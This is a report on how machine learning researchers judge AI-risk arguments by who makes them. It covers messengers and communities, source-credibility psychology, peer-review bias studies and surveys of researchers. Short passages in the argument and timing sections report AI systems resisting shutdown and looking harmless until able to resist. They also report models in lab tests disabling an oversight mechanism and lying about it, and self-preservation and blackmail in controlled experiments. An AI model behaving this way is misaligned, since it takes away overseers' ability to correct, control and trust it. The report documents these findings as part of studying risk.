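# Who Machine Learning Researchers Believe About AI Risk: Messengers, Communities and Labels

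## Who has tried to persuade machine learning researchers about AI risk?

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It produced today's chatbots, image generators and coding agents. Since about 2000, some people inside the field and many outside it have tried to convince ML researchers that more advanced AI could cause human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Either danger is usually called an existential risk.

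Until quite recently, most academics dismissed researchers who worried about AI risk as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Governments now hold summits on the subject, and it has a growing place in computer science departments. The change may be partly due to who was speaking, but advances in what AI could do may have mattered just as much.

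### The argument

AI systems may come to plan and act in the real world far better than people do. Their developers train them rather than program them, and so cannot fully predict or control what goals they pick up. A developer may reward a poor stand-in for what they want, or a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A failure that is only a bug in a weak system could be a disaster in a very capable one, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off, and easier still with more money, computers or influence. The language-model researcher Sam Bowman, in a 2022 guide for ML researchers new to the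 subject, gives the toy example of a machine told to compute pi, where computing enough digits would eventually take all the sun's energy. Such a system would have reason to resist correction, and to look harmless in testing until it was able to resist.

*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The worry that they won't is old, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of it. Experts still disagree sharply about how likely a bad outcome is. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to differing views of what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Some skeptics think AI will never have the necessary abilities, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior in time. An ML researcher can therefore reject the conclusion on its merits, without considering who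 put it forward.

### The people making it

In this report, a messenger is the person or organization that an audience takes to be the source of an argument. ML researchers have heard arguments about AI risk from at least five kinds of messenger.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, popularized the "paperclip maximizer" (an imagined machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else) in a 2003 paper, and argued at greater length that AI could be dangerous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. Stuart Russell, a senior computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's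 highest prize, joined the public warnings in 2023. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warns about the kind of system his company builds.

The fifth kind is the philanthropic funder. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "transformative" AI, according to the publication Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Foundations seldom argue the case in public, but they pay for research, training programs and university posts, and an audience that knows this may associate a grantee's arguments with its funder.

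People move between these categories. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and then became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A researcher who trusts or distrusts Christiano could be reacting to any of these three roles.

### Effective altruists, rationalists and LessWrong

Many of the people in AI safety, meaning research and advocacy on preventing serious harm from AI, have ties to two overlapping communities.

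Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. They look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. At first they mostly supported malaria nets and deworming programs, and later they also took up pandemics and AI. According to Transformer, EA provides a small part of the money for global health but dominates AI safety funding, partly because it entered the field so early. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, lists helping to create the field of alignment research among EA's achievements, citing Bostrom's book, Russell's center and the alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the introduction comes from within the movement, it may give EA too much credit.

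The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI, first online and then in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members use probability theory and the psychology of bias to try to think better. Bowman mentions that they talk bluntly and like to put explicit probabilities and bets on everyday matters. He also says a fair number of long-time safety researchers entered the field through this community, some through workshops that pushed participants hard to work on AI risk. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky launched in 2009, is the community's main forum, and much alignment writing first appears there. The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective companion site.

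The LessWrong and effective altruism communities partly overlap. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents (about 22%) called themselves effective altruists. Among effective altruists surveyed in 2014, 31% had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, a share that had fallen to 8.2% by 2020.

Outsiders often treat these circles as one community, and there is a scholarly case for doing so. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined the forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions through which the circles recruit people and produce claims. They concluded that the circles had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community" with shared values and methods of making knowledge. But they studied the community itself, not how ML researchers outside it see it. A person can also work on AI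 safety and belong to neither group. The case for worrying about AI risk also doesn't depend on longtermism, the view held by many effective altruists that people in the far future matter as much as people now. Bowman points out that an AI catastrophe, on the usual assumptions, would hit a huge number of people already alive.

### How ML researchers decide whom to take seriously

Machine learning researchers build their reputations mainly on conference papers, rather than on journal articles as in most sciences. The most important conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors. Nearly 18,000 reviewers read them and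 recommended decisions to about 1,700 area chairs, who ran the discussions and made their own recommendations. ICLR accepted between 26% and 33% of submissions each year from 2017 to 2025, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026).

A past acceptance works as a credential, sometimes formally. Under ICLR's rules for 2027, newcomers with no paper at a leading conference or journal can submit one paper freely, but any further paper must have a co-author who is qualified to review. The credential is noisy. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) recount NeurIPS experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which two committees judged the same papers. Each time, the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. In a simulation they fitted to those experiments, authors with a past acceptance were better than the rest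 by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, though this estimate, unlike the measured disagreement between committees, depends on the model's assumptions.

Researchers can also reach colleagues without going through peer review. They post preprints on arXiv, a public server, where others can read and cite them before any committee has voted. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety research group FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time a big paper reaches a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter. Work that others find useful then accumulates citations. A working system can also change researchers' minds when papers have not. For years, only a minority of researchers were interested in neural networks. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field changed direction.

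Standing in one part of AI does not always carry over to another. Russell had about as much academic prestige as a computer scientist can have, yet some deep learning researchers in the mid-2010s dismissed him as belonging to "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that machine learning had displaced. This account is based on recollection, not a poll. More generally, people in the field roughly agree on what earns respect, but we can only guess how much each of those things counts when the topic is extinction rather than image recognition.

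AI safety came late to these institutions. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described a field with regular workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and the general AI conference AAAI, but no conference of its own. Many alignment researchers preferred their own forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take around three months, which is slow given how quickly AI moves. The forums have their own credentials. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must first win the trust of existing members, for instance with good posts on LessWrong, and its moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough. A person could therefore be eminent on LessWrong and unknown at NeurIPS, or the reverse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) identifies the forums' heavy reliance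 on trust and reputation as a weakness and proposes open verification as the remedy.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds the institute now called MIRI |
| 2003 | Bostrom publishes his paperclip paper |
| February 2009 | LessWrong opens |
| 2012 | AlexNet starts the deep learning boom |
| 2013 | Russell begins to speak publicly about AI risk |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
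| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference on safe and beneficial AI |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears; Russell's center opens |
| January 2017 | Asilomar conference on AI principles |
| November 2022 | FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder funded EA causes, goes bankrupt; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google; the Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk |
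| November 2023 | First AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park; OpenAI board crisis |
| January 2025 | First *International AI Safety Report* |
| February 2026 | Second *International AI Safety Report* |
| August 2026 | *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* |

### Messenger, message and moment

ML researchers probably took Hinton more seriously in 2023 than they had taken Bostrom in 2014. Hinton's Turing Award may have carried more weight with them than Bostrom's philosophy post, but what the two men said and when they said it are confounds that could also explain the warmer reception. Bostrom wrote about machines that nobody yet knew how to build, while Hinton was talking about the descendants of systems he had helped to invent. In 2014 no program could hold a decent conversation, and by the spring of 2023 anyone with a browser could talk to one that could.

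The content of the message can matter a great deal even when the cause stays the same. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that several thousand AI researchers signed the Asilomar principles of 2017, but a researcher could sign these principles for beneficial AI without believing that AI might kill everyone.

The timing of a warning also affects what evidence is available to support it. The paperclip machine of 2003 was a thought experiment. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues could point to laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. That August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed attempted self-preservation and blackmail among the behaviors seen in controlled experiments under specific circumstances. A researcher who dismissed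 the thought experiment but worries about the tests may not have considered who was speaking in either case.

The audience has changed too. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, and ICLR submissions rose from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025. Submission counts don't measure the number of researchers directly, but growth on that scale means that a large share of today's ML researchers were not in the field when Bostrom and Russell first made their case. Some of the newcomers came because of the risk. Applications to MATS, a program that trains early-career alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Concern among ML researchers as a group could therefore rise a good deal without anyone changing their mind.

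Timing also partly determines who speaks out. Hinton and Bengio went public because the pace of progress had alarmed them. Comparing famous late converts with obscure early ones will therefore always make the famous ones look more persuasive than they are, since they spoke out when the case was easiest to make.

An author-swap experiment would cleanly isolate the messenger's effect. ML researchers would read the same text in the same week, with different author names assigned at random, so any difference in their judgments would come from the names. The experiment would not measure how names affect whether researchers read a text at all, because participants have to read it, while a busy researcher can skip an essay with an unwelcome name on it.

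## What does psychology say about how scientists weigh who is speaking?

Psychologists ran author-swap experiments decades before anyone considered running one on ML researchers. They were studying *source credibility*, which is how expert and trustworthy an audience believes a messenger to be. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) describes expertise as a source's ability to make valid statements on a topic, and trustworthiness as its willingness to make them. An audience may see only one of these qualities in a messenger. An ML researcher may grant that an AI company's chief scientist understands the technology but suspect the motive behind a warning, or may trust a philosopher's sincerity but doubt that the philosopher has ever trained a model.

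Most of this research used students or members of the public. The evidence on scientists is more limited, and nearly all of it concerns peer review.

### The Yale booklets

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951) describes the classic experiment. Hovland and Weiss gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles, on antihistamine sales, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of movie theaters. Each article had a version arguing yes and one arguing no, and either could be attributed to a source the students trusted or one they didn't. The submarine article, for example, was attributed to either J. Robert Oppenheimer or *Pravda*. In what looked like an ordinary opinion survey some days earlier, 94% of the students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had said the same of *Pravda*.

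Right after reading, students moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when it carried a trusted name, and in 6.6% when it carried a distrusted one, such as *Pravda*. These figures subtract the cases in which students moved the other way. Students took in the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84.0% of the quiz questions correctly when the source was trusted and 81.5% when it was distrusted, so they understood the distrusted articles but were less willing to believe them.

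The main figures come from only 61 students, so the results for single topics are shaky. Oppenheimer changed a net 36% of readers' minds about submarines and *Pravda* changed none, but on movie theaters a gossip columnist did better than *Fortune* by about one student. Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a name, so they couldn't tell whether trusted names helped or distrusted names hurt.

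Four weeks later the students answered the same questions again, and the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving both groups 12 to 14% above where they started. The late gain for a distrusted source is called the *sleeper effect*. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students had stopped connecting the content with its author, even though many could still name the author when asked.

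*Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?* (Gillig and Greenwald, 1974) reported seven failed attempts to reproduce the sleeper effect, with 656 participants in all. Later experiments did produce it under narrow conditions, mainly when people read the message before learning that its source was doubtful. The effect probably doesn't help an unpopular messenger on AI risk much. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when a speaker and a position are so closely linked that one brings the other to mind, and many ML researchers who hear "AI will kill everyone" will think of Eliezer Yudkowsky at once.

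### When discounting a speaker is reasonable

An endorsement is evidence for a claim, but it is weaker evidence if the endorser would probably have given it even if the claim were false. The Yale result therefore doesn't necessarily show prejudice.

Suppose a listener gives some claim a 10% chance of being true. An expert then endorses it. The listener thinks this expert would endorse the claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. (All of these numbers are made up.) Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

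new odds = old odds × (chance of endorsement if true ÷ chance of endorsement if false)

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The expert's endorsement is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds become 3 to 9, and the listener should now give the claim a 25% chance of being true.

Suppose a second speaker would endorse the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.85 if it were false, perhaps because they belong to a group whose members nearly all endorse it, or because they are paid to. The ratio is only about 1.06, so the listener should go from 10% to about 10.5%. The second speaker may be cleverer than the first, and more likely to be right when the claim is true, but their endorsement is still very weak evidence because they would probably have given it even if the claim were false. The listener would learn more if this speaker declined to endorse the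 claim, which should lower the estimate to about 7%.

Extra endorsers can add less evidence than they seem to when they rely on each other or on the same source. Ten people who took their view from the same book provide evidence closer to that of one independent witness than that of ten. Suppose one expert's endorsement has already raised a listener's confidence in a claim to 25%. A second expert who judged independently, and would endorse the claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, would triple the odds again and raise that confidence to 50%. If the second expert instead mostly deferred to the first, and would go along with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.9 if it were false, the listener's confidence should rise only to about 26%.

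So an ML researcher who is unmoved by a warning from a committed effective altruist isn't necessarily being unfair. But the researcher could badly misjudge how likely effective altruists would be to endorse AI risk whatever the evidence showed. That is a factual question, and people who dislike a group are apt to answer it uncharitably.

### Speaking against one's own interest

The same arithmetic explains why an unexpected speaker can be so persuasive. Someone who stands to lose by endorsing the claim might do so with probability 0.3 if it were true and 0.03 if it were false. This person will usually keep quiet, but if they do endorse the claim, the listener's confidence in it should rise from 10% to about 53%.

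Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed in 1966 that even a criminal can be persuasive when arguing against his own interest. Their participants read an interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued that prosecutors should have more power, or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more. Adam Berinsky found something similar in American politics, in experiments published in 2017. He tested denials of the rumor that Barack Obama's health reform would set up "death panels" to decide who got treatment. A Republican politician's denial worked better than denials from people whom readers expected to defend the law.

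Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two suspicions a listener may have about a speaker: that the speaker knows the truth but won't report it, or that the speaker has learned only one side of the story because of their background. In their 1978 experiments, speakers seemed less biased and changed more minds when they took the position that their background or audience made least likely.

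None of these participants were scientists judging a scientific claim. It is also often unclear whether someone is speaking against their own interest. An AI executive who calls the company's product dangerous may be putting off customers or advertising how powerful the product is.

### When arguments count for more than names

Experts may not need the author's name to judge an argument. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo based their *elaboration likelihood model* on how much thought people give to a message, which they called elaboration. People who are able and motivated to examine an argument judge it mainly by its quality. People who lack the knowledge, time or interest rely on cues such as the author's reputation.

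Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested this in 1981 on students at the University of Missouri, who heard a proposal to make seniors pass a major exam before graduating. Some believed it would start the next year, and others believed it was ten years away. Students who expected to take the exam responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to whether the proposal came from a high school class or from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor. Attempts to replicate the wider model have had mixed results. In 2016, a project across many laboratories failed to confirm a related prediction, that people who enjoy thinking respond more to argument quality, but Petty and colleagues then obtained the result with a revised procedure.

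ML researchers can examine a technical argument, but they may lack the motivation, since a researcher with six papers to review has little reason to work through a stranger's long essay on extinction. Even motivated researchers may be influenced by the source when the evidence is mixed. In 1994 Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran had students read a description of an answering machine, attributed to either *Consumer Reports* or a Kmart sales pamphlet. When the product was clearly good or clearly bad, motivated readers relied on the description. When the description was ambiguous, the source affected how even motivated readers interpreted it. The evidence about AI systems that don't exist yet looks much more like the ambiguous description, so a famous name could well sway a careful expert.

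### Nobel laureates and novices

Peer review is a good place to look for such an effect, because reviewers are experts and their job is to examine the work. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a real finance paper by two members of the research team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42. A journal editor invited some 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and the researchers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

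For the cleanest comparison, the team took the 313 reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named nobody, and who saw a name, if at all, only on the manuscript. They recommended the following:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Unlike Hovland and Weiss, Huber and colleagues included a group who saw no author's name. Comparing the other groups with this one shows that Smith's name helped the paper and Inoua's hurt it. Huber and colleagues suggest a "halo effect", in which reviewers assumed that a famous author's paper must be good. That assumption could be rational, since Nobel laureates probably do write better papers on average. But reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the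 conclusions, which they could have checked by reading the paper.

The author's name also affected whether researchers agreed to review the paper. Among those who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua, though the gap between the last two could be due to chance. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they accepted judged it less harshly than those who found out later, so little-known authors may attract fewer but more lenient readers.

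This study used one paper in one field, with one pair of names. Smith was among the most eminent economists, and the names could also have led reviewers to guess at the authors' nationality or ethnicity. Weaker signals seem to have less effect. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) had 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rate abstracts, and varied whether the author's country and university were of high or lower status. They found little evidence of bias. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) likewise reports negligible biases when experts rate published papers, but those experts pick which papers to rate, and an author's name may already have influenced that choice.

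### Computer scientists as reviewers

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes the best-known experiment on this question in computer science. At WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names (single-blind) and two who couldn't (double-blind). Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. If a paper had a 25% chance of a positive score from a reviewer who couldn't see the names, these effects would raise it to about 35%, 34% and 41% respectively.

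Seeing authors' names also affected which papers reviewers asked to review. Reviewers who could see the names asked for about 20 papers each, compared with 25 for those who could not, and leaned toward papers from top universities and companies. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the comparison of scores, because a reviewer who picked a paper for its author may already have admired that author.

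Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, found a deeper problem with the WSDM test. The WSDM team used the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of paper quality, but these scores were imprecise. Two blinded reviewers of the same paper often disagreed, and their scores correlated at only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, the scores miss some of that difference in quality, and the missed part appears in the statistical model as an effect of fame. In simulations without bias, the WSDM test could still report bias half the time or more. Stelmakh and colleagues concluded that the test could not establish the WSDM finding, though they did not claim the finding was false.

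The ML conference ICLR has hidden authors' names from reviewers since 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) examined 5,027 ICLR papers and found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell after the switch, though other changes between years may have contributed. Reviewers can still identify many authors by looking up the titles of papers posted as preprints. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ICLR 2026 papers that were on arXiv before reviewing began with papers that weren't. Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions in both groups, but slightly faster for the papers already on arXiv. Across the whole range of prestige, the additional increase was 0.06 to 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on how they measured prestige, and it was largest for borderline papers.

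*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined area chairs' decisions on ICLR papers with borderline scores. At equal scores, papers with no author from a top-25 institution were 3.4 percentage points less likely to be accepted if a preprint revealed who wrote them, but only 0.2 points less likely if there was no such preprint. If chairs had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' papers should have done better afterward than other papers with the same scores, for instance by collecting more citations. The study found no reliable sign of that. One reading is that chairs treated a prestigious institution as a clue to quality, much like the listener in the example above. Double-blind review is meant to prevent this, whether or not the clue is accurate.

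These ICLR effects are far smaller than the one in the finance experiment. The names were less famous, and many reviewers probably never looked them up. ML papers also usually contain experiments and benchmark scores, which give reviewers plenty of evidence besides the author's name. An essay about superintelligence gives readers much less to check, so if names matter most in borderline cases, they may matter more for such essays than for ICLR papers. This is a guess, since all of these studies measured judgments of research papers.

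### Economists judging opinions

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested claims closer to those made about AI risk. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how much they agreed with 15 statements on topics such as fairness, globalization and intellectual property. They randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, a less mainstream thinker or no one. Replacing the mainstream name with the less mainstream one lowered agreement by 7.3%, or about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied). Removing the mainstream name altogether lowered it by 11.3%, or about a third of a standard deviation. Yet 82% of these economists said that people should judge a statement by its content alone.

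Oddly, statements with no name attached did worse than those with an unorthodox name. If economists had only been reacting against an unorthodox ideology, the anonymous statements should have done better. Perhaps any well-known name helps, and a mainstream name helps more.

In an earlier version of the paper, Javdani and Chang (2019) also tested whether the economists were reasoning sensibly from what they knew about the authors. They concluded that the economists were not, partly because specialists in the relevant area responded to names as much as everyone else did. This is some evidence against the idea that expertise makes people less influenced by names. But each participant saw a short statement with no argument behind it, so the specialists had little to use their expertise on. Javdani and Chang also point out that the effect varied with the economists' politics. But economists on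 the left and right could honestly disagree about which authors are reliable, and would then respond differently to the same name.

### Protecting one's place in a group

Scientists may also judge evidence in the way that preserves their standing in a group they value. This is called *identity-protective cognition*, an idea from the study of politics that comes largely from Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale. A researcher whose colleagues all laugh at talk of AI extinction would lose standing by taking it seriously, and so might find flaws in the argument without noticing why.

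In a 2011 experiment on perceived scientific consensus, Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed Americans a fictional scientist with excellent credentials who took one side or the other on climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns. People were much more likely to call the scientist a genuine expert when the scientist's position was common among people who shared their values. If people decide who is an expert this way in daily life, each side can sincerely believe that most experts agree with it.

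In the numeracy experiment, Kahan, Ellen Peters and others gave people a small table of results that was easy to misread. They told some people that the table showed whether a skin cream worked, and others that the same numbers showed whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream. On guns they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, made a similar case about people who score well on tests of reflective thinking. If that is right, ML researchers' intelligence would not protect them from this bias and might make them better at explaining away an unwelcome argument.

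The finding that numerical skill makes political bias worse has not held up well. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand repeated the test in 2023 on a large, nationally representative American sample, with five political issues. People still read the table more accurately when it favored their side, but those with better numerical skills were more accurate whichever side it favored.

Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020 that many of these experiments also can't separate a wish to fit in from honest reasoning by people who start with different beliefs. Someone with good grounds for thinking the climate is warming should think less of a scientist who denies it, just as most people would think less of an astronomer who called the earth flat. People can also reach different conclusions because they start with different beliefs about the speaker. Two listeners might both give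 a claim a 10% chance of being true and then hear the same speaker endorse it. If one thinks the speaker had a 60% chance of endorsing the claim if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false, while the other puts those chances at 90% and 85%, they end up at 25% and 10.5% without either protecting an identity. To tell the two explanations apart, experimenters have to measure people's prior beliefs about both the claim and the speaker. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand did allow for people's prior beliefs about the issues, and some political bias remained.

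### Does professional training help?

Jonathan Koehler reported in 1993 that scientists rated studies as better done when the findings agreed with what they already believed. He argued that this can be reasonable, since a surprising result is more often a sign of a mistake. His work concerned scientists' beliefs about the subject, not their loyalty to a group.

The best evidence on loyalty and professional judgment comes from the law. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave two problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They wrote two versions of each problem, so that a ruling that pleased people with certain values in one version would annoy them in the other. Members of the public were 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that result suited their values.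 The difference was about 12 points for law students, with a wide margin of error, and indistinguishable from zero for lawyers and judges.

Outside the law, the judges split over climate change and the legalization of marijuana along the same lines as the public. Kahan and colleagues concluded that training and experience protect people from dividing this way only on the kinds of problems their profession handles. They thought that the same probably holds for scientists, and that studies of the public are therefore weak evidence of how a climate scientist judges climate data. But they had not tested any scientists, and said that doing so would provide the best evidence.

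If they are right, it matters a great deal whether AI risk falls within an ML researcher's professional judgment. That judgment clearly covers whether a training method will scale. But whether companies will deploy a system they don't understand, or whether people could still switch it off once their economy depended on it, is partly a question about politics and economics. On those questions, an ML researcher may be outside their professional judgment, like a judge asked about the climate.

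## What happens when researchers are shown AI risk material by different authors?

Few studies have shown ML researchers AI risk material and recorded their reactions, and none appears to have shown them the same text under different authors' names. Most of the existing studies are small, and most date from 2022, before ChatGPT, when many ML researchers expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years or never arrive. They still matter because hardly anyone has repeated them, but they describe the field as it was then.

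### Russell's genie

The oldest and largest body of evidence concerns one passage by Stuart Russell. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about the future, used it in the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Russell argues that the danger comes from machines that make very good decisions, not from machines that become conscious. A system that is good at pursuing an objective will often push anything left out of that objective to an extreme. It will also act to stay switched on and gather resources so that it can finish the job. Russell compares this to the genie in the lamp, who gives people exactly what they ask for, not what they want.

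AI Impacts then asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem, and how valuable it was to work on that problem today.

| Survey | At least a moderately important problem | At least as valuable to work on as other AI problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about two thirds | about a third |
| Summer 2022 | 82% | 60% |
| October 2023 | 86% | 70% |

Russell's name and the wording stayed the same, so a change of messenger can't explain the rise. Either researchers changed their minds as AI advanced, or the newer ones were more receptive to begin with. Russell's standing may also have changed in those years, so his name may not have had the same effect throughout. Much of the rise came before ChatGPT. The share who called the problem very important, or among the most important in the field, was 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023, although AI Impacts widened its pool from two publication venues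 to six between the two surveys.

The effect of Russell's name in any one year is unknown because every respondent saw it. It is also uncertain how well the respondents represent the field. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the 2023 survey left out conferences devoted to AI and ethics. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached that year took part, and those already worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies in an *FAQ* on its methods that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". It adds that respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. Overrepresentation of worried researchers could have raised the figures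 in every survey, but it would explain the rise only if it had grown each time.

### The Gates interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who was not an ML researcher, interviewed 97 ML researchers. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and five through recommendations. Their median age was 30, and PhD students were the largest group.

Gates asked the researchers when they expected very capable AI, and then described a "CEO AI" whose owner tells it to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Gates explained that nobody yet knows how to turn wishes like these into mathematics that a machine can optimize. Gates then asked what the researchers thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems would therefore fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Gates also asked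 about the argument that such systems would have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 called the first argument valid. The others mostly objected to its content. Some thought engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, or that testing would catch it, and some pointed out that people have badly aligned goals too. None of these objections is about who made the argument, but few people would tell an interviewer that he or she was the wrong person to make it.

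At the end of July, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

The 51% may include people who came away more skeptical, because Gates asked whether there had been a lasting effect, not what it was. Interviewees who had called the alignment argument valid were less likely to report a lasting effect (about 45%) than the rest (about 60%). The new actions people reported are also puzzling, because none came from the 13 people who had said during the interviews that they might be interested in working on long-term safety.

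The interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show whether it mattered that Gates came from outside the field. Testing that would have required an ML professor to hold the same conversation with a similar set of researchers. Still, the interviews suggest that an outsider could get a serious hearing in a long private conversation, at least from people who had agreed to one.

### Hobbhahn's conversations

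Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, describes how academics responded to a junior insider. Before running Apollo Research, Hobbhahn was a master's and then a PhD student in Germany, and had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety, mostly with PhD students, ranging from invited talks to quick chats in front of a poster. Hobbhahn reports impressions rather than counts, and found most people more open than expected.

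Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive. Hobbhahn suggests this was because their standing depended on their current field, they had seen earlier waves of AI hype fade, and they had more power and experience than a student speaking to them. The last reason is a messenger effect, since the same professors might have listened to another professor. But Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors.

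The 2023 survey by AI Impacts is a useful check on Hobbhahn's conversations with professors, because it covers many more senior people and no student was trying to persuade them. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance that AI able to outdo people at every task would turn out "extremely bad", for example by causing human extinction. The share was almost the same (56.3%) among those with more than 10,000 citations, but lower (48.0%) among those who had spent at least twenty years in their field. Perhaps the professors were dismissing a student more than the topic, but a handful of conversations is too few to tell.

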